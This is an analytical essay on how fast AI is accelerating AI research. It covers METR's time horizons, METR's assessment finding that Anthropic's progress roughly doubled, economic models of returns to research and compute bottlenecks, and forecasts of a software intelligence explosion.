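The best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR records how long people need for each task, and fits a curve that is roughly

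P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task with t = h has a 50% chance of success. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, a three-hour task is two halvings shorter, and the chance rises to 77%.

METR's time horizon for AI models doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly everything in a test suite, the estimate depends on the few remaining long tasks. METR had often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

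Successive doublings of AI time horizons may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons look less impressive and the recent growth more impressive.

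METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a capability update dated 20 November. These capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", according to the full title. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but the models are weaker at judgment than at coding. METR had models design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

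A likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Programs can check code and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Dependence on a good evaluator also limited the earlier methods, but now it affects which skills the models learn.

Time horizons in everyday use may also be much shorter than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks that AI completes inside their companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with the horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap could come from the prediction method, which first converts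 a general capability score into a time horizon. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and real tasks are messier than test tasks.

### Code written and experiments run

AI laboratories often describe the automation of their own research by how much code AI writes. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This rate had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

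Anthropic adds that the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Even if the extra code were equally good, research would speed up by less than a factor of eight. A researcher might spend 40% of the week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If coding took an eighth as long, the same work would take 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 65% of a week, and research would be about 1.5 times as fast.

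The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress. Prime Intellect's agents needed about 10,000 runs to beat a human baseline by 2%, and a single idea from a person can produce a larger gain. An agent that proposes ten times as many experiments can run them all only if it gets more compute or makes each experiment smaller, and the results of small experiments most often fail to carry over to larger scales.

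Laboratories also ask their staff how much AI helps them. A LessWrong comment by wunan mentions an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x. People are poor judges of their own speedup. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the error in self-assessment may well persist.

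In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low at the time, but mainly because of other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic's argument covered only full automation and left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before then.

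### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring progress itself requires data that laboratories rarely show to outsiders. METR gained access to such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly for data analysis.

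The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In its basic form, the index assumes that

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model with C = D scores 50%. Because capability and difficulty are on the same scale, the index can compare models that took different tests, provided the tests overlap enough. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect an acceleration, one fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio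 is 1.9.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on unpublished evidence, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

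Including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, some of the acceleration is only apparent. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports related concerns that Anthropic's models may have become overfitted to the benchmarks and that its earlier progress may have been unusually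 slow. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had already accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so the baseline wasn't a slow period for the industry as a whole.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A simple proportional split of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would mean that AI alone brought the pace to about 1.7. However, METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. Anthropic had also attributed an earlier jump in capability to human research, without publishing the details. In informal polls on the company's chat system, some employees put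 the speedup from AI as high as 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore seems to come mostly from people working faster with AI. This is compatible with Epoch's results, since a model that fails at a whole research project can still save its user days of coding.

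METR saw much more evidence than was published. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. Publishing all the evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

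*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check whether METR considered the right bottlenecks without the redacted analysis. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies.

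The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already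 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and infers that individual researchers must have become far more than twice as fast.

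## What the record implies for forecasts of AI progress

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Whether that pace will level off or lead to still faster progress depends on how much of the research AI does and how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

### Partial automation

Suppose one step takes a share p of research time and a tool makes it s times faster. If everything else stays the same, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

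1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If tuning takes 20% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 1.22 times faster (1/(0.8 + 0.02)). Cutting tuning time to zero raises this only to 1.25 (1/0.8). This is much of the reason large gains on one step have often brought small gains overall, as when AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The same formula gives much larger gains as automation nears completion. If half the work took no time, research would be twice as fast. At 80% it would be 5 times as fast, and at 95% it would be 20 times as fast. We would expect only small overall gains from tools that did a small part of the work, so those gains aren't evidence that a tool that does nearly all of it would also bring small gains.

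The formula assumes that research needs its steps in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers who can tune for free will tune more, and this may partly make up for having fewer new ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with an elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI can do a share p of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research speeds up by at most

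(1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When σ = 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, which gives the simple formula again. Tadepalli's main estimate uses σ = 0.61.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum speedup, σ = 0 | Maximum speedup, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 95% | 20 | about 2,200 |

The value 0.61 comes from a model of how AI automates the whole economy, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. So two forecasters who agree that AI will soon do 80% of the tasks can still disagree by a factor of more than ten about the maximum speedup.

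### When progress feeds on itself

A tool that speeds up research once is different from a loop that keeps speeding it up. Economists describe the difference with a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = cA^(1−β)R^λ.

A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate,

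(dA/dt)/A = cA^(−β)R^λ.

If research effort R stays constant and β = 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. To keep the growth rate constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort.

Suppose free tuning raises R by 25% once, and R otherwise grows as before. Progress is faster at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth returns to its old rate. Efficiency ends up 1.25^r times what it would have been. If r is 1 and efficiency doubles every eight months, the field is permanently about two and a half months ahead.

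Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r > 1. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes eight months.

| r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
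|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 months | 9.3 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 4.3 months | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 11 days | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Progress eventually slows down if r is 0.8 and explodes if r is 1.2, but the time to the first thousandfold gain differs by less than a factor of two. The starting speed can matter more. If AI made software improve ten times as fast at the outset, these times would be a tenth as long.

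AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour L has a share α of the research input and experiment compute K has the rest, then

R = L^α K^(1−α).

If compute K is fixed and labour L is proportional to A, growth accelerates only if αr > 1. With an even split between labour and compute (α = 0.5), r must be above 2. If r is 1.2, αr is 0.6 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The required r is lower if better models are also more skilled researchers, because L then rises faster than A.

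### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. The researchers converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency and used the number of tests per day to measure research effort. They estimated r at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be slightly above 1.

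The estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second would have given an r of 2.4. That shortcut is reliable only if both grow steadily, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

For four other fields, the researchers had only one figure for the rate of progress, and they measured research effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject.

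| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The high value for SAT is less solid than its interval suggests, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of software progress behind it, a doubling every two years, rather than measuring it. In the contest between new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones, software progress was at least as important as hardware progress, and they assumed that hardware speed doubles every two years. The figure for linear programming comes from the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured, which leaves out problems the old solvers couldn't finish.

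Counting authors also attributes gains from faster test computers to people, which overstates r for labour alone. The chess estimate avoids this by counting tests, and it is the only one of the five below 1. It may also be the closest to automated search, since it measures what a field gains from running more tests of proposed changes.

Tadepalli lists several published estimates of r for AI software. One for language models is 1.9, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, and two for computer vision are 1.2 and 1.3, with ranges that include 1. Tadepalli's own estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a chip. Efficiency by this measure has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

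### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as a single number, which is doubtful for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), estimated that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain by replacing the parts of a small modern model with older ones. The changes they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than 100-fold.

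Most of the missing gain appears only in large models. The researchers trained Transformers and older LSTM networks of various sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training text adds a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

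The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a better-tuned LSTM might reduce it. Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with 72% of the total gain, while Ho and colleagues had earlier credited it with only about 20%. Gundlach and colleagues also leave out everything after 2023, including reasoning models.

If the pattern is right, part of what looks like research progress comes from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger Transformers of the same improved type. Its efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the improved type is always twice as efficient as the ordinary one. The growth measured against the LSTM requires no new discoveries and would stop if compute stopped growing.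 Estimates of r based on such figures are therefore too high for a world in which only software improves.

Scale also makes automated search harder. An important change may look minor, or even harmful, in the small experiments that an agent can run by the hundred. Combining the gains from many such experiments is also misleading. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they got a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9.

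### Whether labour can replace experiments

With a fixed labour share α, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If labour and compute are harder to exchange, research has a ceiling. A common formula for this is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is negative if each input limits the other. If L and K both start at 1 and labour becomes unlimited, R approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2 this is 32, and with ρ = −1 it is only 2. Tom Davidson, who researches the economics of AI, discusses the first case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and puts the maximum speedup at about 30.

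A maximum speed-up of 30 times would still allow decades of progress in a few years, so compute can limit an explosion without preventing a dramatic acceleration. With ρ = −1, however, even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would little more than double the pace.

The data don't settle which is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can exchange labour for research compute. Their baseline model suggests that labour can easily replace compute. A second model, which accounts for the rising expense of experiments near the size of the best AI models, implies that labour can hardly replace compute at all. Which estimate applies depends on whether progress needs experiments that large.

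Those who think more research labour can make up for limited compute point out that researchers can design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has also changed enormously without stopping progress. Architecture search supports both sides. Within two years, researchers had cut the compute it needed by a factor of thousands, by sharing weights among candidates, but rankings based on the shared weights were often wrong.

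The strongest evidence for the bottleneck is how companies use their compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and that the rest went mostly to experiments. Automated researchers also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so at least one company now finds it worthwhile to give agents compute that could have gone to experiments.

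### Forecasts of a software-driven explosion

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for an explosion in AI progress. They ask whether progress would accelerate without more chips once AI has fully automated AI research, and they put r between 1 and 4. One advantage of their argument is that it needs only continued software progress, at returns that some fields have already shown, and no new factories or power stations. Its weak points are the step from r > 1 to αr > 1 and the assumption that returns measured while compute was growing would stay the same without that growth.

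In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave a median of about one year from AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding to superintelligence, with no increase in training compute and wide error margins. They published a revised model that December. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast that an AI model could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration below the level of the best models. Even if this happens, progress may not explode, because the returns from a fully automated process can still be too low.

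Tadepalli asks what happens while automation is still incomplete. An explosion then requires software to become efficient enough to supply more and more AI labour, and AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up the rest. Each requirement can be expressed as a return that must exceed 1. The estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 above. The estimate for the takeover of tasks is 3.45, based mainly on the growth of METR's time horizons.

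When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't a probability. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion followed in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The figure of 3.45 seems too optimistic. The model behind it assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, but in Epoch AI's tests the best AIs failed to meet the staff's standard even on ordinary research work. The model also leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, which would make explosions rarer.

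Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler test, which assumes that tripling research effort triples software efficiency and so adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to triple research effort again, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup after a gain of about 16 points, or 9% per point, and this is probably an overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

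### Cotra's inference from doubled progress

Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and works backward to how much faster its researchers must have become. The first step is to separate software from training compute, which also contributes to progress but hasn't grown faster because of AI. If software accounted for 60% of earlier progress and compute for 40%, doubling the overall rate requires software progress to be (2 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast.

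The second step accounts for researchers' need for compute to run experiments. If labour and compute count equally, making software progress 2.7 times as fast takes 2.7² ≈ 7 times as much labour. Cotra's own range at this step is 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of accelerated progress, the speedup needed today is roughly tenfold.

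A tenfold speedup means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. This is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. It also roughly matches the 12-fold speedup from the staff polls that METR gave little weight.

The result is very sensitive to its inputs. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. The table shows the first two steps repeated for different values, with the same 60% and equal weights for labour and compute. The 1.7 is the share of the acceleration that METR roughly guesses is due to AI.

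| Overall pace | Software progress | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |

The weight given to labour matters as much. Doubling the pace takes a labour speedup of about 4 times if labour counts for 70% of the research input, and about 26 times if it counts for 30%. A tenfold speedup is therefore a reasonable central guess, but the evidence is also consistent with a much smaller or larger one.

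Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, raising the pace from twice the old rate to four times would require the labour speedup to rise from 7 to 36. With fixed compute and equal weights, the loop would sustain itself only if r were above 2, or if better models added to research labour faster than efficiency grows.

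Cotra's tenfold figure would also not clearly pass Cunningham and colleagues' test. Spread over the same 16 index points, it comes to about 15% per point, right at the threshold. But the threshold applies to total research effort, and if labour accounts for half of that, the figure drops to 7.5%. The models in use by October had probably gained more than 16 points, which would lower the figure further.

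Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. AI progress could therefore keep accelerating for years, even if software improvements alone could never sustain that acceleration.

### How far the history of automated design applies

Earlier tools searched a space that people had fixed in advance. ParamILS could find excellent settings for Spear but could not add a parameter. Many plateaus in this history came when a tool had exhausted its space, and people ended them with new ideas, such as the Transformer or a pretrained model for tables. Agents that write code can add to the space themselves, so their gains might last longer.

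It is uncertain how often AI systems will find fundamentally new ideas. The 3SUM result shows that an AI system can find an idea that many experts thought didn't exist. In machine learning, though, Prime Intellect's agents found no fundamentally new method in any of their runs. Testing a new architecture requires training a model, whereas the 3SUM proof could be checked without training one.

The older tools also changed slowly. A tuner released in 2011 was no better in 2012 unless people had improved it, whereas an agent gets better whenever its underlying model does. In Prime Intellect's tests, newer models closed far more of the gap to the human record than older ones did. This is a good reason to expect more from agents than from the older tools.

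The older tools, however, worked under unusually good conditions. Tuning eliminated Clasp's failures on chessboard puzzles but made it slightly worse on LABS, where the tuners could do only an eighth as many runs. An AI company can afford very few full-size training runs, so its agents have to rely on small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found the largest gains where small experiments are least informative.

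Some parts of AI research, such as speeding up kernels and running finished models more efficiently, have tests that need little time or compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" there that later fade. If training splits its compute equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, even unlimited improvement can at most halve the total compute needed, and further progress depends on the other process. This closely resembles what happened with tuning and kernel optimization, and is probably where the analogy holds best.

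### Which forecasts the history supports

The history fits forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research unevenly. Gains should be largest in work that a program can check, and overall progress should speed up less than the automated steps do. Benchmark scores should also rise faster than the ability to do messier work. The whole record counts against forecasts in which eight times as much code produces eight times as much progress.

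The history is much weaker evidence that automation will always stay marginal. The older tools did only a small part of the work, so the partial-automation formula predicts small gains from them regardless of how later tools perform. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. In a 2025 pilot study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's figure of a doubling at Anthropic uses a different measure and covers only one company, but it makes those forecasts look low.

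The history can't show whether fully automated research would lead to explosive progress, because no earlier tool did all the research in its field. It also can't show when that would happen. The estimates of r come from periods when people did the research and computers kept getting faster, so they can't show what would happen if AI did the research on a fixed number of chips.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that better evidence has to come from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measuring how much progress each team makes. Using AI agents instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
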